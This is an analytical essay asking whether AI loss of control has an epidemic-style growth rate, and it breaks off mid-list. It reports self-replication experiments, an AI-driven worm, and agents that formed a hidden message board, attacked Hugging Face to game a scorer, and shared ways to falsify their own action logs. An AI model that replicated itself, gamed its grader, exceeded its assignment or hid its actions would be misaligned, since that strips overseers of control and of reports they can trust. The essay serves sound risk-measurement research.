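# Whether AI loss of control has a measurable growth variable like an epidemic's reproduction number

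## What a growth variable is and what one for AI would need

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter. It comes in degrees, from one system that ignores its instructions for an afternoon to a world in which nobody could regain control. Researchers now treat it as a subject of its own, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, has a section on assessing the risk.

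Epidemiologists track an outbreak by the number of people infected and the reproduction number, which indicates whether the outbreak will grow. Lenders can track a debt similarly, by the sum owed and the interest rate. The question is whether loss of control over AI has such a growth variable, meaning a measurable stock whose current size drives its own further growth, together with the rate of that growth. The six main candidates are the number of self-copying AI systems and the resources they hold, unsafe behaviour that spreads from one AI agent to another, the share of AI labour that resists oversight, the growth of AI capability (which AI-driven research may feed), the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, and the number of reported incidents.

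Warnings that people could lose control of AI before anyone notices often rely on the arithmetic of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, official counts lag while infections keep doubling, so the true number of cases can be many times the known number. The same reasoning applies to AI only if some quantity is multiplying at a measurable rate. Without such a quantity, a delay in detection may still be dangerous, but nobody can calculate from its length how much has gone unseen.

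### Growth rate, reproduction number and generation interval

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the number of people infected today or the money owed tonight. Its growth rate, r, is its proportional change per unit of time. When r is constant, a stock that starts at N₀ reaches N₀e^(rt) after time t. Its doubling time is D = ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69/r.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case produces before it ends. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) derives it from the simplest epidemic model, where R is the number of people an infectious person infects per day multiplied by the number of days they are infectious. If each infectious person infects 0.4 people a day for five days, R is 2. The number of active cases grows when R is above 1, stays level when R is 1, and shrinks when R is below 1.

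R is a pure number, cases per case, with no unit of time. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, complained in a footnote that people often wrongly call it a rate. An R of 2 means that infections roughly double each generation (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022, *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*), but R doesn't measure how long a generation takes.

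That missing quantity is the generation interval, T, the average time between one case and the cases it produces. Suppose every case produces its successors exactly one interval after it began. Over a time T the number of new cases then multiplies by R. By the definition of the growth rate it also multiplies by e^(rT). The two must be equal, so R = e^(rT), or

r = ln(R) / T.

If R = 2 and T = 5 days, r is 0.693 / 5, or about 0.139 per day, and the stock doubles every 5 days. If T is 50 days instead, the stock doubles every 50 days.

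One infection can have a higher R than another and still spread far more slowly, as two examples in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) show. Cases of the 1918 influenza grew at a median rate of 0.20 per day across 45 large American cities, which means they doubled every 3.5 days. With a generation interval of 2.85 days, that growth rate gives an R of about 1.7. Hepatitis C cases grew at 0.096 per year, so they took about seven years to double. With a generation interval of around 20 years, that gives an R of 2.9 or 6.8, depending on the formula.

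The two values for hepatitis C differ because of an assumption about timing. Real generation intervals vary, and cases that pass an infection on early speed up growth more than late ones slow it down. In the simplest epidemic model, where the intervals vary a good deal, the growth rate is r = (R − 1) / T. With an R of 2 and an average interval of 5 days, r is 0.2 per day and cases double every 3.5 days, compared with every 5 days if all the intervals were exactly 5 days. So e^(rT) is the highest R that an observed growth rate allows.

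For AI, r would probably be easier to estimate than R. An analyst can estimate r from the slope of the case counts on a logarithmic scale without knowing how one case leads to the next, although noisy counts need smoothing and the choice of method affects the result. Estimating R also requires the generation interval. Parag and colleagues simulated an epidemic with the timing of Ebola and deliberately assumed generation intervals a third too short. Their estimates of R shifted, while their estimates of r stayed mostly stable.

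R is more useful than r to someone who wants to stop the growth, because it determines the share of transmission that control measures must prevent. That share is 1 − 1/R, which is half at R = 2 and about 93% at R = 15, a typical value for measles. It does not depend on how fast the epidemic spreads. Someone who knows only r can tell how urgent the problem is but not how much transmission must be prevented to end it.

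Neither number stays fixed. As people recover and become immune, each infectious person meets fewer who can still catch the disease, and R falls. Exponential growth is temporary, so a forecast that extends it has to account for what will eventually limit it.

### Several kinds of case at once

Some infections pass between different kinds of host, so a case of one kind produces cases of another. Epidemiologists handle this with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new cases of each type one case of each type produces. Diekmann and colleagues use the example of an infection that people catch from insects and insects catch from people. Suppose one infected person infects 8 mosquitoes, and one infected mosquito infects 0.5 people on average. One infected person then leads to 8 infected mosquitoes, followed by 4 people, 32 mosquitoes and 16 people in successive generations. Infections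 of people quadruple every two generations, so the average growth factor per generation is √(8 × 0.5) = 2. This number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the whole system grows per generation in the long run, and it serves as R. Because R is above 1, the infection spreads, even though each infected mosquito infects fewer than one person on average.

Diekmann and colleagues note that when R exceeds 1, any first case can start an epidemic only if every type of case can produce every other type, directly or through intermediaries. The link between R and r now also depends on who mixes with whom and on each group's generation times. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* derives this relationship. The same construction could in principle couple several AI stocks, if someone could fill in the table.

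### Debt as a second model

Debt can grow by itself even though it has no cases or generations. If a government borrows only to pay the interest on what it already owes, its debt grows at the interest rate, i, while the country's income grows at rate g. Each year the ratio of debt to income is multiplied by (1 + i) / (1 + g), so it rises whenever the interest rate exceeds the growth rate of income. At 5% interest and 2% income growth, the ratio rises about 2.9% a year and doubles in roughly 24 years.

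For debt, the threshold is a comparison between two growth rates, which may fit AI better than an epidemic's fixed threshold. A growing population of AI systems need not weaken human control if people's means of overseeing it grow at least as fast. Debt also makes it easy to separate growth caused by the existing stock from growth caused by something outside it. Interest arises from the existing debt, while a new loan to build a railway adds to the debt but is not caused by it.

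### How much a reporting delay hides

The detection lag, L, is the time between an event and its appearance in the data people watch. Suppose a stock has been growing at a constant rate r, and every event reaches the data exactly L later. What people see today is the stock as it stood a time L ago, which is N(t − L) = N(t)e^(−rL). Dividing the true stock by the observed one gives e^(rL), and because r = ln 2 / D, this equals

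2^(L/D).

With a doubling time of 3 days and a lag of 12 days, the stock doubles four times during the lag, so the backlog factor is 16. A health office that knows of 500 cases then faces 8,000, and it would face 16,000 if the lag were three days longer. If the stock is shrinking, the data overstate it.

In *The exponential growth of a pandemic*, a Rappler interview about COVID-19, the writer Tomas Pueyo estimated current infections from deaths. Someone who dies today probably caught the virus three weeks ago. If one infection in a hundred is fatal, that death implies about 100 infections at the time, and if cases double every week, those 100 have since become 800. An essay by Pueyo that Rappler republished shows the same gap between true and known cases in data from Hubei, the Chinese province where the first large outbreak occurred. It compares the official counts with the number of people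 who actually fell ill each day. Nobody could have known that number at the time, but the Chinese health authorities reconstructed it later because doctors had asked patients at diagnosis when their symptoms started.

Shorter lags help a great deal when a stock is growing like this. In a simulation in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, a government that adjusted its restrictions using two-day-old counts had 80% fewer cases than one that used 14-day-old counts, and its restrictions were slightly lighter on average. This is partly because stale data limit how forcefully a government can react.

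The backlog factor assumes that growth continued at the same pace throughout the lag, and it leaves out cases that never reach the data. If the authorities consistently find one case in ten, the true stock is ten times the backlog-adjusted estimate, but the slope of the counts still gives the right r. A change in the share they find is a bigger problem because it distorts the slope, which rises when reporting improves and falls when cases are better hidden.

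### Degrees of loss of control

The outcome of concern in an epidemic is clearly illness, but people do not agree on what counts as loss of control of AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews existing definitions and concentrates on two that came out of wide consultation. The code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, sets a higher bar, requiring AI systems to be outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A coding system recently wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU code, but not under the Safety Report's definition,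 since people had no trouble regaining control.

The playbook offers a scale with three degrees instead of a single definition:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers outcomes that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

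The scale is based on severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues could measure neither directly, so they used economic cost as a proxy. They set the boundary of Deviation at $1.4 billion by adjusting for inflation a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used for a cyberattack of national importance.

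The scale is useful for sorting outcomes, but it would not work as a gauge. Stix and colleagues extracted 40 scenarios of loss of control from 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. The lowest estimate was $30 billion, so these 12 include no examples from the mild end, where early measurement would have to take place. Both dimensions also rest on the same cost estimate, so the graph effectively holds one number per scenario. The playbook also leaves out the gradual disempowerment of people because its cost is too uncertain to estimate. In that scenario, AI systems mostly do what people ask, but people hand over so much control that they can no longer take it back.

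A scheme from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, comes closer to continuous monitoring. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven indicators, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and set out warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, signs appear only in research and controlled tests. By Level 3, several incidents in real use show consistent patterns, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would allow time for measurement if they are right. But the levels are ranks with no defined distance between them, so nobody can compute a doubling time from them. The scheme also includes no mechanism by which incidents at one level produce those at the next.

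### Five tests for a candidate

The arithmetic of epidemics and debt applies to a candidate for AI only if the answer to all of these questions is yes.

1. Can people count its units? Two doctors with the same test will mostly agree on who has an infection, and a dollar owed is a dollar owed. AI has less obvious units. The file of numbers that makes up a trained model can run as thousands of copies at once, and a copy can stop and restart within seconds. Counting the file as one case or as thousands changes both the stock and R.

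2. Does the stock produce its own increase? A steep curve is weak evidence of this. The number of smartphones in the world rose for years because factories made more of them, and no phone ever made another. It helps to imagine removing half of the stock. If half of all infectious people went into isolation, new infections would fall by about half, and a debtor who repays half of a debt halves the interest. If half of all phones broke tomorrow, sales would go up.

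3. Is there a threshold between growth and decline? For an epidemic it lies at R = 1, and for a debt it lies where the interest rate equals the growth of income. A running total has no such point, since it can slow down but never fall. Without a threshold, people who try to contain the stock have no target, and they cannot tell a measure that merely delays the growth from one that ends it.

4. Can anyone estimate the rate before serious harm occurs? Outbreaks usually allow this because they supply many individual cases early on. Even then, estimating R directly takes detailed knowledge of how the disease runs its course, which is often missing at the start, so epidemiologists tend to infer it from r, as *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains. A few AI disasters at $30 billion each would come too late for anyone to fit a curve. AI may also pose a difficulty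 that viruses do not. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include scheming among their indicators, by which they mean that a system covertly pursues goals of its own while it appears to comply. If such systems became better at concealment as they multiplied, the share that people detect would fall, and the measured growth rate would come out too low.

5. Does more of it mean less human control? Infections are worth counting because a fairly steady fraction of them leads to serious illness. The number of AI systems in use has no comparable link to control. A company that runs twice as many copies of a chatbot, under safeguards that still work, has not lost control of any of them. A candidate could therefore pass the other four tests and still measure only the success of the AI industry. To pass this one, its growth has to take something away from people, such as the ability to switch a system off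 or to make a decision without it.

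## Self-copying AI systems and the money and computing power they hold

Of the six candidates, the number of AI systems running without authorisation comes closest to an epidemic. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) could copy itself onto new machines, and the copies could do the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents copying themselves, securing computing power and evading shutdown until they form a self-sustaining population that keeps running after its original task ends, without anyone's permission. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced rogue replication as a threat model in 2024, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

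Self-copying AI systems easily pass two of the five tests. Copies make more copies, and people have to find each system running without permission before they can stop it. Counting the units and estimating how fast they multiply are harder.

### A population model

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of self-copying AI systems the way biologists model animal populations. Its unit is an active AI system, with a model, tools, memory and computing budget, that can help add more units. An idle copy of a model's file does not count as a unit, and neither does a hijacked computer with no working AI on it. A controlling program and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. This definition removes much of the ambiguity about what to count, but an investigator would have to examine each system closely to apply it.

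New units need not be copies. Agents could also steal the credentials for a paid AI service and run more agents on it, or recruit a system that is already running. In the simplest version of the model, each unit makes its own attempts to add others, and an attempt takes an average time τ. Three more quantities then determine what happens:

- q is the chance that one unit's attempt succeeds.
- κ is the average number of units that a successful attempt adds.
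- μ is the fraction of existing units that the population loses during the time τ, because they exhaust their budgets, lose access to their computers, or because someone shuts them down.

In that time a population of N units gains κqN units and loses μN, so its rate of change is

dN/dt = N(κq − μ) / τ.

The population grows when q exceeds μ/κ and shrinks when q is lower. The reproduction number follows from the same quantities. A unit with a chance μ of disappearing in each interval lasts 1/μ intervals on average, and it adds κq units in each of them, so

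R = κq/μ.

Suppose that q is 0.1, κ is 2 and μ is 0.05. A unit then lasts 20 attempts and each attempt adds 0.2 units on average, so R is 4. If defenders removed units four times as fast, R would fall to 1 and the growth would stop. The growth rate r is (R − 1)/T, where T = τ/μ is a unit's average lifetime. The simplest epidemic model has the same formula, so the analogy is exact up to this point.

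A stock of unauthorised AI can also rise while R is below 1, if people keep adding to it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) models how unapproved tools accumulate inside a company. The number of ordinary unapproved tools levels off, because employees add them at a limited pace and the company retires a share of them each month. But some AI agents create further tools themselves, so the stock grows without limit unless the company retires tools faster than the existing ones produce new ones.

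Suppose that each month employees add 0.5 tools per head, the company retires 10% of the stock, and existing tools create new ones equal to 5% of the stock. R is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, and the stock eventually settles at 0.5 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 10 tools per employee. But it climbs for many months first, and someone who looked only at the curve could easily mistake the growth for an outbreak. To estimate R, the company would need to know who or what created each tool.

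### Populations that grow only when they are large

So far each unit works alone, and R does not depend on the number of units. Crawley and Tanaka then let all N units make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, it adds κ units for each existing one. The reproduction number becomes κp(N)/μ, which rises with N if larger groups succeed more often.

They expect larger groups to succeed more often because they think of an attempt as a search through a branching set of options. Searching one level deeper resolves the same fraction of the remaining failures each time, but it also multiplies the work by a constant factor. The chance of failure therefore falls as a power of the work done. If the group divides the search well, the work is proportional to N, which gives

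p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate in a tested group of N₀ units. The exponent β, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, sets how much a larger group helps. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In their main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, μ/κ is 0.20 and β is 0.035. At that β, a doubling cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, which seems negligible. Over many doublings it is enough to carry R past 1:

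| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 463 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 1.4 |

A population of 400 such agents would die out, while one of 500 would grow, even if each agent's abilities stayed the same. These parameters are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold, but they chose the scale with real systems in mind. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

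Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In an epidemic, by contrast, R falls as the infection uses up its hosts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports the same pattern for attacks that spread between AI agents, where R drops below 1 as uninfected agents run short. An early estimate of R therefore tends to overstate an epidemic's later growth, provided that people and the pathogen do not change. For collaborating agents, an early estimate would understate later growth.

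The count of rogue systems would also make a poor early warning. Below the threshold the population shrinks, so the model has no slow initial rise to detect. The population also cannot reach the threshold by its own average growth. Either somebody has to start it above that size, or the agents have to improve until the threshold drops below the number already running. A large starting group is plausible because companies deploy large groups for their own purposes, and in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents inside OpenAI coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. Monitoring therefore needs to cover the size of authorised fleets and how their success rate changes with size. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that companies enlarge their agent populations gradually, in controlled environments, and measure p(N) at each stage.

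Such measurements would have to be very precise. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example above, the lower value puts the threshold at almost 1,800 agents and the higher one at fewer than 90. Each fit rests on only three data points, from a task that does not involve adding units. The loss rate matters just as much, since raising μ/κ from 0.20 to 0.25 moves the threshold from 463 to about 2,900.

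The prediction that R keeps rising also depends on assumptions that would fail at some population size. The model holds κ constant, which assumes that computers and credentials never run short, and μ constant, which assumes that defenders find a million agents no easier to notice than a hundred. It also assumes that the agents coordinate well. If they all depend on a bottleneck, such as one program that evaluates all their findings, useful work levels off. In Crawley and Tanaka's version of this case, the threshold rises to about 550, and if β is below about 0.026, no population of any size grows. In another version, congestion eventually makes a larger group less effective. Only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow in that version, so a growing one would settle near the upper figure. Agents that could split into separate groups would avoid that limit.

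### What experiments have measured

Nearly all the evidence so far is about q, the chance of success. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures it in parts, with a set of tests called RepliBench. These tests cover acquiring resources, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing them on new computers, and keeping them running there. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

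That rise is in ability on simplified tasks and doesn't measure how many copies exist. The models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing themselves and keeping access. The AI Security Institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where a system must complete several steps in a row undetected. If a system had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

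In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole sequence of breaking into another computer and setting up a working AI system there. Newer models succeeded far more often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs. These models installed a smaller model because they had no access to their own weights. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied themselves, and the best of them also succeeded in 33% of runs.

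The targets were easy, each with one planted weakness and no defences. The percentages also leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. One open-weight model refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 19% of the rest, or only 7% of all runs. The 19% figure is more relevant to a person releasing a self-copying system, who can easily remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse. The 7% figure is more relevant to a model spreading on its own initiative, since one that refuses when asked is presumably less likely to do so.

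The copies could also copy themselves. In a separate demonstration, a system spread through three successive machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help after the initial instruction. When Air and colleagues ran later steps of a chain many times, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the targets differed.

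Guan, Blanchard and colleagues came closer to observing an outbreak in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). They released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. Across 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or about 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs, so no AI company could have cut off its access to the model.

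Smaller models could spread to far more machines, including household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected hardware. The researchers ran one model split across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). In a separate test on a simulated network, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect such models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

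Nolan reports that when small models in these tests left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If the other quantities stayed the same, an increase to 84% would nearly double R. Accumulated experience would then be a second reason for R to rise during an outbreak, and unlike collaboration, it does not require a large population.

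The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. Their own software launched the programs, they told the programs to spread, and the target machines required no login. This is a good reason not to read the results as a forecast of spread on real networks, but it does not undermine the narrower finding that some open-weight models can carry out the whole sequence when nothing blocks them.

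Whether models can copy themselves is also a separate question from whether they will try. The AI Security Institute found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. In the spread experiments described here, people told the systems to spread, so the results are most relevant to cases where someone releases a self-copying system on purpose. They don't show how often a system would start spreading by itself.

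### Why a success rate is not a reproduction number

A success rate alone, whether 81% or 6%, doesn't show whether R is above or below 1. R is κq/μ, and these experiments provide almost no information about μ, the rate at which copies are lost, because nobody was trying to find and remove them. The best self-copying model had a success rate of 33%. If each success adds one unit and the population loses 10% of its units in the time an attempt takes, R is 3.3. If it loses half in that time, R is about 0.7 and the population dies out.

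The length of an attempt also matters, because a unit can make many short attempts before anyone stops it. If an attempt takes an hour and a unit survives for ten days on average, it gets 240 tries. Even if 99% of them fail, it leaves 2.4 successors, provided it does not run out of targets. So the low success rates in the Palisade experiment are not very reassuring unless defenders can remove copies quickly.

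An experiment's design can also limit the R it can show. In Palisade's chain, each copy faced a single new target, so no copy could have more than one successor. The network experiment allowed branching, but its totals don't reveal R either. An average of 20.4 new copies came from 21.4 systems, counting the original, or about 0.95 successors each. Dividing new cases by total cases in this way gives a figure just below 1 for any outbreak that starts from one case, however fast it grew. R has to be estimated from the early generations, before targets become scarce, and a network of 33 machines has room for only about five doublings.

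A test could include losses. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a simulated environment in which an automated process periodically scales down the services that agents are running. This makes μ greater than zero, but the experimenters choose its value. The real value depends on how quickly security teams, cloud companies and owners of insecure devices notice an intruder, and on whether agents learn to hide. It also differs between places, because a data centre has staff who can switch machines off, while the owner of an infected television box may never find out.

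Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days. A doubling time of three days, for example, would mean an r of about 0.23 per day. They describe this as slow, and it is slow compared with ordinary computer worms that can spread around the world in hours. But slow growth does not imply a low R, as hepatitis C shows. Copies on neglected household devices could likewise produce few new copies per day but survive for a long time, and defenders would have to prevent most of the spread to end it. Nobody has yet observed such a replicator in the wild, so no one can check the estimate against a real count.

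Companies now have less formal reason to collect the missing numbers. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, then downgraded it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the relevant list of thresholds. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

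### Money and computing power

An agent that pays for its own computers can run out of money and stop running even if nobody shuts it down. This part of μ is easier to analyse than detection. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an online essay on self-copying AI, illustrates the break-even condition with a GPU that costs $1 an hour. An agent that reliably earns that much can keep running indefinitely. If it earns more, it can pay for further copies, and their number starts to grow roughly exponentially.

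An agent that breaks even can survive, but its growth depends on what it can do with a surplus. Suppose a copy earns $1.50 an hour, pays $1 an hour for its GPU, and needs $120 to set up another copy. It can finance a new one every 240 hours, so the population doubles every ten days. If a copy runs for 25 days before someone shuts it down, it earns a surplus of $300, enough for 2.5 successors, so its R is 2.5. Detection therefore matters even when the agent's business is profitable, because it limits how long each copy has to earn the money for successors.

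The hourly price of a GPU also understates what an agent has to earn, because the agent must pay for the computing time used on failed jobs too. An agent that completes half its jobs needs two attempts, on average, for each job a customer pays for. Long jobs can require many more. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake, it would complete a 40-hour job only about 1.5% of the time. It would need roughly 68 attempts of 40 hours each, or 2,700 hours of computing, for one success. If mistakes became less likely as a job went on, the cost would be lower, but it would still rise faster than the length of the job. Greater reliability would reduce the number of attempts needed, while cheaper GPUs would reduce the cost only in proportion to their price.

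A business that employs agents can pay people to check their work, but a rogue agent would have to check its own or sell to customers who tolerate errors. Its first income would therefore more likely come from short jobs whose results are easy to verify. It would also need a way to receive and spend money. In its 2025 paper on RepliBench, the AI Security Institute found that models struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies require. An agent could get around this with help from an accomplice or someone who had been deceived.

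An AI system that steals computing power doesn't have to break even. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm ran on the machines it infected, so each new copy cost the attacker nothing. But owners of hijacked machines have a reason to remove the intruder, while a cloud company has less reason to investigate a customer who pays on time. A population that steals may therefore have lower costs but a higher removal rate μ than one that pays, so a cost estimate alone can't show which would grow faster.

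Resources can also grow without any copying. Suppose an agent controls a fund that earns 5% a year, and its only expense is one GPU at $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year. If the fund starts with more than about $175,000, it grows even if the agent does no more work. If it starts with less, it eventually runs out. As with Crawley and Tanaka's collaborating agents, growth depends on whether the stock itself is above a threshold, but here the threshold comes from a fixed cost instead of teamwork. If the fund were growing, an investigator who counted running systems would still see one agent, even though it could afford to hire more people or rent more computers every year.

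A growing population of paying agents would probably level off, as the essay on autonomous replication predicts. Copies with the same skills compete for the same customers, both with each other and with the authorised AI services that companies run at scale. As more copies offer the same work, the price falls towards the cost of computing, the surplus shrinks, and R approaches 1. Their demand for GPUs may also push up the price of computing. The essay compares the likely outcome to an endemic virus, which stays in circulation at a steady level and is hard to eradicate. At that point r is zero, but people may still be unable to shut the population down.

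Tracking this second stock would require adding up what AI agents own, which their account balances measure poorly. If a company gives a purchasing agent $50,000 and the right to spend it, the agent controls the money from day to day, but the company can withdraw it, freeze the account or lower the spending limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limits on cumulative spending as one way for a company to contain its agents. If the agent trades well and the balance doubles, the company has gained money without losing any control.

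The relevant stock is the money that an agent can spend and no person can take back. A cryptocurrency wallet would qualify if only the agent has the key and no company can block the transfers. An ordinary bank account would not, because the bank can freeze it, at least once it knows that something is wrong. Many cases would fall in between, such as an account in the name of someone who has forgotten about it. A public ledger can show how much a wallet holds, but not who else has the key. Unless investigators separate out the money that people can take back, a total for all agent-run wallets will rise every time a company gives an agent a budget.

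## Unsafe behaviour that spreads from one AI agent to another

An unsafe plan can spread among AI agents that are already running, whereas self-copying systems add new ones. One agent writes the plan into a message or a shared file, and another reads it and acts on it. Only text is copied and the models' weights stay the same, so this also differs from a trait that training passes on to later models. The stock is the number of running sessions that follow the plan, where a session is one agent's run and everything it has read and written during that run.

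In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

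Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended because of flaws in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Other plans spread less widely. Agents also shared a method for falsifying the record of their own actions, but METR found it in use in only about 7% of the transcripts. METR may have missed some cases, and not every agent had time to read about the method.

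### Contagion or a common cause

Agents can behave alike without infecting each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, many had the same problem with their tasks, and all of them used the internal software repository where the board was hidden. In a separate episode, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, points out that agents could converge on such a place through common inputs or independent discovery, as well as through messages from other agents. Independent discovery did happen at OpenAI, where the agent that founded the main board did not know that other agents had set one up about five hours earlier.

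There is better evidence of transmission for the attack itself. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects and turned to Hugging Face after one of them posted a working method for getting in. METR could also trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and sometimes an agent's reasoning shows where it got an idea. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes on the board independently, a few hours apart. A later agent looked at another agent's mailbox, noted that this was a new convention, and made its own. A graph of the number of mailboxes would not have shown which were invented independently and which were copied.

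Even if every agent had caught the plan from another, the number of participants would have been a poor measure of how fast the plan spread. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. Three hours later the total was 76, whereas it would have been 2,809 if it had multiplied by 53 again. Much of the later increase came from outside, when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs.

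A message board also makes it harder to separate an outbreak into generations. If one post persuades 300 readers, that is one case with 300 successors. Sustained growth requires some of those readers to persuade others, and the count of 300 provides little evidence about whether any of them would have.

### A model of unsafe sessions

Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, adapt a standard epidemic model to agents. Each session is in one of four states:

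- Susceptible: its text so far contains no unsafe plan.
- Exposed: it has received an unsafe plan but has not acted on it or passed it on.
- Infected: it follows the plan and can pass it to others.
- Recovered: it has returned to safe behaviour, or someone has isolated or reset it.

Recovery gives no lasting immunity, and a reset session can become susceptible again. Two sessions of the same model can be in different states at the same time, because the states describe what is in each session's text.

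The model separates the first deviation from adoption. A first deviation occurs when an agent on an ordinary task comes up with an unsafe plan by itself. This can be very rare per decision and still be likely somewhere in a large fleet. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per decision and the fleet makes 100,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one deviation is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. But sessions that share a model and a prompt may fail together, and an investigator could mistake the resulting cluster for contagion.

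Adoption happens when an agent receives an unsafe plan from elsewhere and follows it. An agent that almost never invents a forbidden shortcut may still take one that is part of work already under way. A company can't learn about adoption by testing its agents one at a time on tasks that contain no such plan, because those tests only show whether an agent deviates on its own.

Let d be the average number of handoffs during an unsafe session, meaning occasions on which another session takes in its text. Let q be the chance that the recipient adopts the plan. Each unsafe session then produces

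R₀ = dq

new ones on average. The subscript marks the value at the start of an outbreak, when almost every other session is still susceptible. Because d depends on how long a session stays unsafe, stopping unsafe sessions in half the time would halve R₀, and so would cutting their contacts in half or making recipients half as likely to comply.

### How readily agents adopt a plan

To estimate the behavioural part of this model, Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios in which an agent can take one specific forbidden action. The scenarios include refunds, medical communication, software releases and the shutdown of a model. Each agent faced every scenario under three conditions:

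- It received a legitimate task.
- It received a direct malicious request.
- It received the history of an unsafe run in progress and the instruction "Continue".

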